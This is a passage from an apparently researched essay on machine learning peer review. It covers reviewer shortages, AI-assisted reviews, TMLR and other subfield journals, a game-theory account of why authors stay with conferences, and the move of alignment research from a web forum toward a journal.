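The ICLR figures come from Huang and include withdrawn papers. The ICML total is inferred from a Chinese news report, *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026), which gives the number of accepted papers and puts the 536 spotlights at 2.2% of submissions.

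At NeurIPS, the number of reviewers has grown about as fast as the number of papers. Reviewers handled an average of about four papers each in 2014, and slightly more than four in 2025 if every paper that year had four reviews. But the conference now has trouble finding experienced people. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that the chairs had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, many of whom had never done the job. New topics had also become popular before there were enough experts to review them, so even experienced reviewers could struggle with papers on those topics. This is a particular difficulty for young subfields that depend on a large general conference.

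The 2025 chairs described several other problems:

- Some authors had formed collusion rings, in which people arrange to review one another's papers favourably, and others had set up fake reviewer accounts. The chairs therefore relied less on reviewers' bids for papers and more on matching software, which probably produced some poor matches of its own.
- Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair.
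- Some reviewers delivered late or hardly reviewed at all. The chairs could now withhold an author's own reviews until that author had finished reviewing other people's papers. In 11 cases they rejected a paper because one of its authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

The last rule is a crude but sensible response to Vardi's complaint that nobody has much reason to review well. It punishes innocent co-authors, and although it can make people submit reviews, it can't make the reviews good. Recruiting reviewers is difficult for smaller jobs too. To judge the 477 proposals for its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly reviewers with a good record from earlier years, and recruited 353.

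### AI-written papers and reviews

Language models make it quicker to write papers and careless reviews, but a careful review still needs a person who understands the paper. Liang and colleagues, cited by Huang, estimated from word patterns that a language model had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews. Their estimates for four conferences in 2023 and 2024 ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%. The method does not show whether the reviewer or the model made the judgement, so some of those sentences may only have had their English corrected. The share is probably higher now because the models have become much better since then.

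The problem is worst for papers without experiments or proofs, because a model can write a plausible paper of this kind in minutes. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view or a research direction. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in this track to be substantially written by people, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. The track's chairs acknowledged that AI can make researchers more productive, but thought AI-written papers were an acute risk to peer review.

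At the end of October 2025, the arXiv announced that its computer science section would take surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Review at a workshop would generally not be enough. The change did not affect ordinary research papers. The arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and that language models had made such papers easy to write. Its moderators had never been obliged to accept surveys or position papers, so formally this changed its practice, not its policy.

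For surveys and position papers, though, the rule reversed the original practice in the arXiv's computer science section, where authors posted first and sought certification later. Anyone proposing a new research direction in a position paper must now get it accepted by a journal or conference before posting it there, or else publish it on a website or forum. The moderators had few other options, since they could not closely read hundreds of surveys a month.

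### How many reviews a published paper uses

Barak doubts that journals would bring more careful reviews. If researchers write X papers a year and will spend Y hours in total reviewing them, the average paper gets Y/X hours wherever it is published. The arithmetic is correct, but reviewers can spend those hours in very different ways.

Suppose each conference accepts a fraction *p* of submissions, and authors resubmit a rejected paper until a conference accepts it. A paper gets in at the first attempt with probability *p*, at the second with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, and so on, so the average number of attempts is 1/*p*. At *p* = 0.25, a paper needs four attempts on average, which takes 16 reviews if each attempt gets four.

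The calculation assumes that every paper has the same chance in every round, that authors never give up, and that every conference is equally selective. The first assumption matters less than it seems to. If everyone resubmits until accepted and the number of papers is steady, conferences must accept as many papers a year as researchers write. If they accept a quarter of submissions, each paper must be submitted four times on average, even if strong papers are accepted quickly and weak ones are resubmitted many times.

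Authors giving up makes more difference. If they stop after three rejections, the average paper goes through 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 = 2.3 rounds and uses about nine reviews, but 42% of papers never appear. The conference still uses 16 reviews for every paper it accepts, because some reviews go to those papers. What happened to the papers rejected in 2014 suggests that many authors do stop or move to a less selective conference.

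These reviews are wasteful because each committee starts from scratch. If a reviewer spends three hours on a paper, sixteen reviews take 48 hours, split among four groups of reviewers who repeat much of the same reading. The community could instead spend those 48 hours on four reviews of 12 hours each, which is long enough to check a proof. Barak's average would be unchanged, but the paper would get much more careful refereeing.

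One way to move in that direction without finding new reviewers is to reuse reviews. If a rejected paper kept its reviews and each later committee added only one, the average paper would need 4 + 3 = 7 reviews instead of 16. But one unfair review could then hurt a paper's chances at later conferences, and NeurIPS currently tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews.

The other way to reduce the reviewing load is to accept more papers. At an acceptance rate of 34.4%, the highest that Beygelzimer and colleagues considered, a paper would need on average 2.9 rounds and fewer than 12 reviews. Their results suggest that decisions would be no more arbitrary. A shortage of space does not explain why NeurIPS stayed more selective in 2025, when its chairs accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. But readers and employers would learn less from an acceptance, and some would look for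 another way to pick out the best work.

Barak also took Y as fixed because in 2016 all reviewers were people. Software that could reliably check proofs or rerun experiments would increase Y for both conferences and journals.

### How TMLR works

TMLR accepts more papers and lets the same reviewers see a revision. Its founding editors were Raia Hadsell of Google DeepMind, Kyunghyun Cho of New York University and Hugo Larochelle of the Mila institute in Montreal. When they announced it in December 2021, they mentioned crashing review software and overcrowded poster halls, but they were more concerned that conferences had become too exclusive, slow to reach decisions and stressful because of their few fixed deadlines. JMLR was no substitute because it was slow, mostly published long papers and accepted extended versions of conference papers. TMLR would take conference-length papers that no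 conference had published.

The journal opened on 24 March 2022. In *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) reported that they had recruited more than 150 action editors and 1,500 reviewers. Because the journal limited how many papers each person handled, this was enough for only 150 submissions a month. If more arrived, TMLR would close temporarily instead of giving reviewers extra work or making authors wait.

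An action editor decides whether to accept a paper by asking two questions, which TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* sets out:

1. Does accurate, convincing and clear evidence support the paper's claims?
2. Would at least some of the journal's readers be interested in the findings?

If both answers are yes, the editor should accept the paper even if its contribution is modest. An author whose paper fails the first question can often fix it by claiming less. The second question is much easier to satisfy than the significance criterion at NeurIPS, and a paper on an unfashionable subject can pass even if only a few readers care about it. This is close to the model that Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested debating. It removes much of the judgement on which reviewers disagree most, though they may still disagree about whether the evidence is convincing.

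The researcher with a gap in her convergence proof would have a different experience at TMLR than at NeurIPS. She can submit on nearly any day, although the journal has closed for about five weeks around the New Year in each of the last two winters. She suggests an action editor, and the editors-in-chief assign one within a week. The editor may reject the paper at once, for example because it is out of scope or the journal has no reviewers who know the subject. Otherwise the editor assigns at least three reviewers, and the manuscript appears publicly on OpenReview without her name. Anyone may offer to review it, but the editor may decline.

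TMLR's reviewers don't see one another's reports until all are in, which keeps their first opinions independent. The reports then become public. The author replies and, most importantly, can upload a new version with the proof repaired, which the same reviewers can check. The reviewers may submit final recommendations once at least two weeks have passed since the last review appeared. The editor then accepts the paper, accepts it subject to minor changes, or rejects it. After a rejection, the editor says whether a heavily revised version would be welcome. An author who resubmits must link to the old submission and list the changes, so the next reviewers can start from the previous reviews.

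TMLR keeps rejected papers and their reviews online permanently, except for papers the editor rejected without review. NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private by default. Birman and Schneider argued that conferences encouraged rough drafts by making rejection painless. A public record might discourage such drafts, but probably not by much, because authors remain anonymous unless they choose to reveal their names. Authors who reveal their names can't resubmit the paper to TMLR.

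TMLR accepts modest papers, so it points out the important ones with certifications, which are public labels on accepted papers. An outstanding certification is equivalent to a best paper award at a conference, and a featured certification is roughly equivalent to a talk or spotlight. Other certifications mark surveys, reproductions of earlier work and papers by the journal's best reviewers. TMLR judges a paper's soundness before publication and its importance afterwards, sometimes more than a year later. Barak had also wanted to separate these two judgements, but with a conference judging importance first.

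### Results and costs

TMLR published 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023, according to *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). Submissions had risen from about 100 to about 150 a month. The median time from submission to decision was 97 days for conference-length papers, compared with 126 at NeurIPS, and 113 days for longer papers. The comparison with NeurIPS understates TMLR's advantage, because conference authors must also wait for the next deadline. ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025* counted 1,432 papers published in the journal in 2025.

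In 2024, TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that it reviewed to a decision, or 51% of all submissions, counting those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. With three reviews per paper, it needs between four and six reviews for each paper it publishes, compared with 16 at a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions. The real difference is still large, but this comparison somewhat overstates it. TMLR's reviewers also have to read revisions, some of its papers had presumably been through conference reviewing first, and the authors who choose it may be more careful than average.

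TMLR is also subject to Barak's limit on reviewing hours. Although submissions increased by half in 2024, the number of reviewers fell slightly, from 2,098 to 2,026. Action editors often complained that they could not find reviewers who replied. The median time to a decision rose by six days and was well above the 60 to 70 days that authors would wait if everyone met the journal's deadlines. When TMLR ran short of action editors, it more than doubled their number by recruiting NeurIPS area chairs who had published in the journal, so the same people were reviewing for both.

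### Whether TMLR replaces conferences or feeds them

TMLR is still much smaller than the major conferences. In 2025 it published about 1,400 papers, roughly a quarter as many as NeurIPS alone. Conferences no longer have to review those papers, since TMLR counts as archival publication, but this only slightly reduces the load on conferences that receive more than 20,000 submissions each.

Papers published in TMLR originally had no conference audience, and the editors have steadily tried to give them one. Two smaller conferences featured TMLR papers in 2023. ICLR invited featured and outstanding TMLR papers to its 2024 meeting. It planned to invite about 100 for 2025, and 75 were eventually selected. In October 2025, TMLR joined a permanent arrangement with all three main conferences.

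According to ICML, authors may ask to present a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR through this journal-to-conference track if it appeared in JMLR or TMLR within roughly the past two years. The paper must not extend an earlier conference paper by the same authors, and it can be presented through the track only once. A TMLR paper also needs a featured or outstanding certification, or a new certification that the journal awards if the reviewers and action editor think the work suits a conference. Nobody reviews the paper again, and it does not appear in the conference's proceedings. Each conference accepts every eligible request until it fills its 150 places.

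The track had an immediate effect on NeurIPS. In 2025 the conference's journal papers came from JMLR and the *Annals of Statistics*, with none from TMLR. In 2026, 64 of the 88 journal papers came from TMLR. Together with JMLR's 16, they filled only 80 of the 150 places, so a lack of space apparently did not keep other authors away. Some may not have had the right certification, and others may not have wanted to travel.

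For now, TMLR competes with the conferences for papers, because an author can't publish the same work in both. It also supplies them with presentations that need no further reviewing, which makes it a conference-journal hybrid like the database researchers' journal. Acceptance by the database journal is enough to earn a paper a place at the meeting, but a TMLR paper also needs a certification. The judgement of importance that TMLR's founders removed from acceptance decisions therefore still determines which TMLR papers are presented at conferences.

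Whether TMLR can grow much larger probably depends on how employers value its papers, and there is little evidence about that. By Chen and Konstan's signalling argument, a paper in a journal that accepts half or more of its submissions should count for less than a NeurIPS paper, even if reviewers checked it more thoroughly. A certification could make up some of the difference, but only if the hiring committee knows what it means. Cho and colleagues reported that several authors had asked TMLR to get listed in Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial databases of journals, because publications might not otherwise "count" at some institutions, which they recalled included universities in South America and Europe. Scopus approved the journal in January 2025. At those universities a TMLR paper may now count for more than a NeurIPS paper, for the same bureaucratic reason that led Hermenegildo's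 logic programmers to publish their conference papers in a journal.

TMLR also gave small subfields a way to get permanent publication and expert review without founding and running their own journals. In 2022 Hadsell and colleagues hoped that guest editors would award certifications for special topics, in partnership with a workshop or small conference. By 2024 the journal had partnerships with specialist conferences on lifelong learning, automated machine learning, learning on graphs and reinforcement learning. A subfield still has to persuade some of its own experts to review for TMLR, since an action editor can turn away a paper that nobody in the reviewer pool is qualified to judge.

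## Which machine learning subfields founded journals, and why most did not

Researchers in some branches of machine learning and neighbouring fields have founded their own journals. The table lists five that opened between 2012 and 2024.

| Subfield | Its meetings | Journal and year opened | Founders' reason | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | ACL, EMNLP and others | *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), 2012 | Journal-style review for conference-length papers, plus a conference talk | Open; published 82 papers in 2025 |
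| Explanation and interpretability | VISxAI workshop | *Distill*, 2017 | Academic credit for interactive articles | Closed to submissions since 2021 |
| Learning theory | COLT and ALT | *Mathematical Statistics and Learning*, 2018 | No home for the best mathematical papers | A journal of the European Mathematical Society |
| Data-centric machine learning | Workshops and a NeurIPS track | *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (DMLR), 2023 | More chances to submit, longer papers and a broader scope | Open; in its third volume |
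| Reinforcement learning | RLC | *Reinforcement Learning Journal* (RLJ), 2024 | A focused place to publish, with credit for students | Publishes the conference's papers once a year |

Other subfields founded conferences but not journals. Fairness researchers meet at FAccT, which publishes its proceedings through ACM. The conferences on causal learning (CLeaR) and graph learning (LoG) publish theirs through PMLR. ACM now has a journal for AI security, *Transactions on AI Security and Privacy* (TAISAP), but it is too new to show whether such journals last.

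Of the five journals in the table, all but RLJ are free-standing, meaning their editors choose papers separately from any conference's program committee.

### Proceedings called a journal

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had plenty of places to meet. Glen Berseth of the Université de Montréal, who helped found the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), told the podcast TalkRL that a single NeurIPS had held eight or nine workshops on the subject. But the large conferences often had other priorities, and he wanted somewhere to publish as well as talk, partly so that students would get more credit for their work.

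RLC first met in August 2024. According to UMass Amherst, the host, 550 people came, and the conference accepted 115 of nearly 300 submissions. Each paper has only two reviewers. A senior reviewer who knows the topic checks that the work is new and technically correct, and the other can be less specialised. The organisers did not want reviewers to guess how important a paper would become, which Berseth thought even experts did badly. These criteria are much like those of the journal TMLR, so a subfield can evidently adopt them without a journal of its own.

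The accepted papers appear in the Reinforcement Learning Journal (RLJ), which is best understood as conference proceedings. RLJ describes itself as independent and RLC as an associated event, but it has one deadline a year, and its 2026 editors were also the conference's program chairs. *RLJ 2026* (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026), the web page for that year's papers, calls them the conference's "pre-proceedings".

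The name may still help authors, because a university that counts only journal articles might accept an RLJ paper. RLJ also has an ISSN, the number libraries use to identify a periodical.

### TACL and ACL Rolling Review

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main society for researchers who write programs that process human language. It has had a journal, *Computational Linguistics*, since 1974, and in 2011 it decided to add one for shorter papers. Ido Dagan, a past president of the society, announced the plan in *New ACL journal Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics (TACL)*. He presented the new journal as another route to ACL's annual conference, because researchers who published in TACL would also get to speak there.

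The first editors, Michael Collins and Dekang Lin, worked out the details that autumn. ACL's *2012Q1 Reports* (2012) list the websites of JAIR, JMLR and the database researchers' journal as examples for TACL to follow. ACL's executive committee approved the plan in December, after two rounds of changes.

TACL opened on 1 May 2012 with 35 action editors and almost 200 reviewers. Authors could submit on the first of any month. Three reviewers then had three weeks to report, and the action editor could ask for a revision. In *2012Q3 Reports*, Collins and Lin (2012) counted only 15 submissions in the first three months. They had rejected five of the first six outright and encouraged a revision of the sixth. They thought early summer, just after the conference deadlines, was an awkward time to submit, and they expected more papers in the autumn.

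TACL grew. It received 739 submissions in 2024 and had accepted 93 of them by the time of ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025). In 2024, authors presented 63 TACL papers at the society's two largest conferences. But TACL is still much smaller than those conferences. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Volume 13* (2025) contains 82 papers, whereas ACL (2026) accepted 4,459 for a single meeting: 2,296 for the main conference and 2,163 for a second tier called Findings.

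TACL may also have lost some of its appeal when the society's conferences adopted its best feature. A reviewing committee at ACL had found that program chairs were rejecting good papers to keep acceptance rates low, and that authors then resubmitted them, which created more work for reviewers. In June 2020 ACL (2020) proposed a system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which separates reviewing from selection:

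1. An author submits a paper to a common pool. An action editor finds reviewers and summarises their reports. The author can then revise the paper and send it back, usually to the same people.
2. When satisfied with the reviews, the author sends them with the paper to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. If they don't, the author can take the same reviews to another conference.

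Conference authors could thus get a revision checked without going to a journal. Tetreault (2021) announced in *ACL 2022 and NAACL 2022 conferences are moving to ACL Rolling Review!* that two of the society's main conferences would take papers only through ARR.

The committee's proposal also had to deal with acceptance rates, because some institutions use them to judge conferences. Once reviewing was separate from conference selection, authors with poor reviews might never ask for a place, and a conference would look less selective than it was. One suggested solution was to find the median review score of a conference's accepted papers and report what share of all reviewed papers had scored at least as high. If 16% had, the conference would report an acceptance rate of 16%, however many papers it had turned down.

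### Long proofs and datasets

Two of the journals in the table were for papers that conferences handled badly. In *New journal* (2017), Gabor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson wrote on behalf of the editors of *Mathematical Statistics and Learning* that there was "no venue for top level mathematical publications" in their area. JMLR and the *Annals of Statistics* already published long proofs about learning, so Lugosi and Mendelson probably meant that the area lacked a journal with the standing of a leading mathematics journal.

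Learning theorists also found a way to use conferences without giving up journals. ALT's *Submission instructions* for its 2026 meeting allowed papers of any length, although reviewers did not have to read past page 12. After acceptance, authors could publish either the full paper or a one-page abstract with a link to a full version elsewhere. Publishing only the abstract presumably makes it easier to submit the full paper to a journal later. Most machine learning conferences could offer the same choice with almost no extra effort, but it would help only authors who want a journal article.

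DMLR is for research on the data used to train and test models. In the launch announcement, its founders acknowledged that NeurIPS already had a good track for new datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). But the track ran once a year and had accepted only 36% of submissions in 2022, so most authors had to wait a year to try there again. The founders also wanted to publish longer papers, methods for producing data as well as finished datasets, and special issues on narrower topics.

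The journal has published the sort of paper they had in mind. The second volume, DMLR (2024), includes a 73-page comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a model's error rate is. That volume and the third, DMLR (2026), also include chapters from a book on running AI competitions. Neither the comparison nor the chapters would fit into the nine pages that NeurIPS allows.

### Distill

*Distill* had the most unusual aims of the five journals, and its editors explained in detail why they stopped. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google Brain, launched it on 20 March 2017. Michael Nielsen, a member of its steering committee, complained in *Distill* that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s (Nielsen, 2017). He wanted articles that would let readers change a model and immediately see the result.

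One early example was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a common technique for speeding up training. Readers could adjust its diagrams to see when the technique helped. Building the diagrams also showed Goh gaps in the mathematical picture he meant to explain. *Distill* published new research, tutorials, reviews and occasional essays, and became especially well known for work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models.

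According to *Distill*, researchers who made such things often got no credit unless they also wrote a conventional paper about them. The founders hoped a proper journal would change this, so they gave *Distill* peer review, an ISSN and a listing in Google Scholar, and refused articles already available elsewhere in much the same form.

Distill reviewed articles in three stages. An editor first took one to four weeks to decide whether the submission was suitable. Outside reviewers then took one to three months to judge whether it advanced discussion in the field, was outstandingly clear and was honest about its weaknesses. After publication, readers could raise further problems, and the journal could display a serious one in the margin if the author did not address it. The whole process took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the reviews of published articles became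 public.

At first the editors also helped authors redesign and rewrite their articles. They were volunteers with other jobs, and Distill (2018) estimated that this work took 20 to 80 hours per article. After a little over a year, the journal had published 12 papers, which had been cited 23 times on average and had helped attract more than a million readers. The editors noted that a high average is easier to achieve with so few papers. That summer they stopped promising to mentor authors because some authors were waiting a long time for a decision.

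In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that became indefinite. The editors were burnt out and no longer believed that a journal could achieve what they had founded it to do. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good interactive articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. Authors needed time and a rare mix of skills more than they needed a venue, since an article often took more than 100 hours and few of them were good at both research and design.

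Being a journal had also made some of *Distill*'s work harder. An editor who spent weeks helping an author might then have to reject the article. If the editor had contributed enough to be a co-author, someone else had to decide. Few people could write these articles, so the editors wrote a fair number themselves, and critics accused them of using the journal for self-promotion. *Distill* declined several articles by its own editors that it thought readers would value.

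Downes reports that Kent Anderson, the publisher who had been sceptical about JMLR's costs, thought *Distill* should add an editorial board and a layer of management. More editors would have spread the work and made conflicts of interest easier to handle, but the articles would have taken just as long to write.

The editors concluded that most papers would do better if authors published them themselves, on the arXiv or their own website. Self-publication is fast and allows any format. Authors can also ask colleagues for comments first. The editors thought this informal review was usually quicker and more useful than a journal's, because authors have every reason to organise it promptly and colleagues are trying to help rather than deciding whether to accept the paper. *Distill* had provided neutral ground for co-authors from different institutions, but a separate website for each article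 could do that too.

They made an exception for a few important or controversial papers, and suggested concentrating formal review on these because they had found that reviewers worked far harder when they thought the review mattered.

This is a good argument from people who had tried the alternative, but it rests on their impressions of how universities behaved. It also works best for authors who already have readers and helpful colleagues. A student at a little-known university may have neither, and an outsider can't tell how carefully an author's friends read a draft. *Distill* is also weak evidence against ordinary journals, because it ran into trouble mainly from its editors offering far more help than TACL or TMLR ever did.

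### Why a conference was usually enough

A new subfield can usually get started inside a general conference. NeurIPS created a track for data researchers and held several workshops a year for reinforcement learning researchers, so neither group urgently needed a journal. Founding one made more sense once a subfield needed more than the conference offered, but by then its researchers had already built their reputations at the conference.

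Preprints removed another reason to found a journal, because authors no longer need one to reach readers. A new journal therefore has to attract authors with its reviewing and reputation, and it has no reputation when it opens.

Reviewers are scarce too. According to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), the system received 10,518 submissions in January 2026 and 17,087 in May, an increase of 62%. The number of reviewers rose by 23%, to 10,636, while the number of qualified area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424. With three reviews per paper, reviewers would have had to write almost five each. A new journal in language processing would have to recruit reviewers from the same group.

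ACL Rolling Review (ARR) responded by rationing reviews. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October, requires every submission to name a qualified person who will review or chair for ARR. Nobody can be named on more than two papers, and submissions without such a person enter a lottery for any remaining reviewing capacity. This is hard on newcomers, but 38% of the May submissions had come from authors with no available publication record, and other people had to review those papers.

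Getting a journal into the commercial databases that some universities rely on can take years. TACL received its first impact factor in July 2022, ten years after it opened, because Web of Science had only recently begun to index it, according to TACL's *Announcements*. TMLR got into Scopus faster, in under three years. But almost three years after DMLR opened, its website still listed its ISSN as pending (possibly because nobody had updated the page).

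Hiring committees are probably the largest obstacle. Ehud Reiter, one of TACL's editors-in-chief, suspects in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* (2026) that much of the growth in submissions comes from people who need a certain number of papers at well-known conferences to finish a doctorate, get a job or win promotion. He would prefer lighter reviewing at conferences and more serious work in journals, but admits that the journals could not yet cope. ACL's 2026 meeting had more than sixteen times as many submissions as TACL received in 2024.

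### Why nobody wants to move first

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a good paper and can send it to an established conference or a new journal. The journal would review their papers better, but employers will respect it only if it publishes good work. The table gives invented career values for each pair of choices, with Ana's value first.

| | Ben chooses the conference | Ben chooses the journal |
|---|---|---|
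| Ana chooses the conference | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Ana chooses the journal | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

Ana and Ben both do best if they both choose the journal. If Ana moves alone, she gets 1 instead of 3, because her paper sits in a journal nobody has heard of. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both authors at the conference or both at the journal, because in either case neither gains by switching alone. Ana and Ben can therefore stay at the conference indefinitely, even though both would do better if they moved to the journal together. This is how Bouma-Sims's path dependence works for individual authors.

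Ana should choose the journal only if she thinks Ben is more than two thirds likely to choose it too. If she puts that probability at *q*, the journal is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to her on average. The conference is worth 3 whatever he does, and 1 + 3*q* is more than 3 only when *q* is more than 2/3. With thousands of authors, she would have to be confident that a large share of her field would choose the journal.

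With **eminent editors**, researchers lose less by moving alone, because employers may trust the editors before they know the journal. If a lone move is worth 2 instead of 1, the journal is worth 2 + 2*q*, and Ana needs to be only a little over 50% sure that Ben will join. Eminent editors also make her more confident that he will.

All the free-standing journals in the table, including *Distill*, had respected researchers behind them, so such support doesn't guarantee survival. JMLR's forty signatories lent their names and also publicly moved together. The Alignment Journal has also recruited prominent people, including Paul Christiano, who originated a widely used method of training language models from human feedback.

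**A tied conference** helps more. If a journal paper also earns a talk at the usual meeting, Ana might lose nothing by moving alone. Her payoff for doing so rises to 3, which makes the journal worth 3 + *q*, so she should choose it if there is any chance that Ben will too. RLJ had nearly 300 submissions in its first year because each submission to the journal was also a submission to the conference. TACL's slow start shows that a talk alone may not be enough at first, when authors don't yet know what to expect from the journal.

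**An unserved kind of paper** lowers the value of the conference to its author instead. If Ana has a 70-page study that the conference would make her cut to nine pages, the conference might be worth only 1 to her. The journal is then at least as good for her, even if Ben doesn't publish there. DMLR, *Mathematical Statistics and Learning* and *Distill* all started this way. Starting this way is safe, but it limits growth because most authors in a field write papers that the conference handles well enough. *Distill* had so few potential authors that its editors considered lowering their standards to publish more.

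A tied conference therefore looks like the most effective of the three, but five journals are too few to be sure, and the table omits plans that researchers abandoned before announcing them. The game also assumes that the journal can take everyone who wants to move, which is no longer true of TACL. In July 2026, TACL (2026) warned authors to expect longer waits because submissions had risen sharply and reviewers were harder to find. In November, it began rejecting new papers from most first authors who had submitted another in the previous three months.

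## Alignment research from a web forum to a journal, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the team behind the discussion site LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The team wrote in the Forum's founding FAQ that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but that they thought a forum was more promising now that the internet existed, because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The Forum was faster, but researchers soon disagreed about how much peer review it provided, and in 2026 some of them opened a journal.

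### The Forum as a substitute for a journal

In 2018 alignment researchers were posting their work on company blogs, personal websites and LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's developers (Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock) thought none of these sites suited discussion among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field. Only members could post on the Forum, and the developers planned to add new members slowly. Each post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote outsiders' best posts and comments to the Forum.

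Membership was a certification of sorts, but of authors rather than papers. A reader could infer that other researchers took the author seriously, but not that anyone had checked the argument. Members' votes added some information, although a vote takes a second and doesn't come with reasons.

The Forum also published things that no journal would. Before the launch, 34 invited researchers rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. Informal discussion of methods and background assumptions averaged 4.1 out of 5, nearly as high as new machine learning research (4.2) and new theoretical research (4.4). A forum was a sensible thing to build first for a small group still arguing about which problems to work on.

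The same 34 people predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. Nearly three years after the AI Alignment Forum launched, its *Welcome & FAQ!* reported several hundred contributors, about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or nearly two posts and eight comments a day. That is four or five comments per post, but a comment could be anything from a word of thanks to a refutation, so the numbers don't show how closely anyone read the work.

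The founders' argument was stronger for spreading results, which the internet had made almost free, than for judging them. A journal editor asks a particular expert to read all of a paper, including the dull parts. Forum readers read what interests them, so a popular post may get dozens of critics while a long proof gets none.

### Where the papers went

Alignment research was never published only on the Forum. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a progress report by the organisers of an alignment conference, says the field's early work appeared mostly on the Forum, on LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. After deep learning took off, far more work on alignment and safety came from machine learning conferences and company laboratories. The organisers thought this newer work focused heavily on near-term problems that researchers could test by experiment. They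 accepted that this was partly justified, because capable models had made very useful experiments possible. But conceptual, highly mathematical or long-term research still had no suitable conference or journal.

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues also complain in *An Alignment Journal* (2026), the plan for the new journal, that machine learning conferences overvalue short-term capabilities and often have no place for research that goes beyond conventional computer science. Journals in mathematics, philosophy or neuroscience will consider such research, they write, but the editors and referees often don't know the alignment literature or why its problems matter. Workshops accept it, but attending them is expensive, and a workshop paper adds little credibility when researchers explain AI risks to the public.

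Researchers also had reasons of their own for staying away from reviewed venues. In a discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a call for reviews by one of the Forum's founders, a commenter listed four:

- Reviewed venues were slow, and people considered four months good.
- They had few expert reviewers in alignment, so reviews dwelt on distractions.
- Many reviewers made little effort.
- Many alignment researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept, and a bad first experience put them off.

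An independent researcher agreed with the last point and wished someone would teach them. The commenter replied that learning this is one of the main things doctoral students do in their first year or two. Conference publishing therefore suited alignment researchers with a machine learning doctorate much better than those who came from mathematics, philosophy, or outside universities.

### Attempts to review forum posts

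According to *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an early forum post, the only real peer review of alignment research by people who knew the subject took place in private Google documents. Readers without access could only guess at that review from the names an author thanked. Forum posts rarely got feedback that deep, and the post assumed that conference reviewers mostly ignored the wider safety questions.

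In 2021, Forum contributors Shimi, Collman and Perret tried reviewing posts publicly and in depth, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. They hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official process on the Forum. One reader warned that the prospect of public review might upset some authors and discourage them from writing, a problem the Alignment Journal's editors would later face too.

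*Review AI Alignment posts* reported that many people in the field wanted more review. The founder who wrote it had hesitated to create anything official, partly for lack of time and partly because alignment was "quite preparadigmatic", meaning researchers did not yet share standards for good work. As a stopgap, the post asked researchers to use LessWrong's annual review, in which readers reassess and vote on posts from an earlier year. Readers had nominated 88 alignment posts.

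Rohin Shah, who had compiled one of the Forum's first series of posts, doubted that this would help. He often found alignment posts confused or poorly argued, but he thought reviewers could fix that only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect them to. He predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing and say little about its details. Shah gave authors feedback on papers privately. He estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

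Another commenter pointed out that reviewers can catch errors even if they make as many mistakes as authors, as long as the mistakes are different. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The extra work he estimated may be the more serious problem. If a public review takes an expert ten times as much effort as a private one, experts will write few unless somebody rewards them.

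The commenter who had listed the four obstacles was considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. A second commenter objected that a separate journal would split the field's attention, since researchers already had to follow the arXiv, company blogs and individual researchers' sites. This commenter wanted all relevant work gathered on LessWrong and the Forum, and any money for reviewing spent there.

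This worry is reasonable in a field of a few hundred people, but it applies more to where readers find papers than to who reviews them. A journal can announce its papers on the Forum, as the Alignment Journal planned to do, and recruit referees from neighbouring fields who would never have read the Forum. The more immediate obstacle was a lack of time. A third commenter had heard several people suggest a journal or conference, and thought they hadn't started one mostly because they were busy and didn't know how to do it well.

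### The Proceedings of ILIAD

The people who eventually started a journal first organised ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment. About 120 people attended it in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers thought that game theory and cybernetics had both benefited from an early conference followed by a journal, and they decided to do the same. Several people warned them that publishing proceedings was an enormous amount of work.

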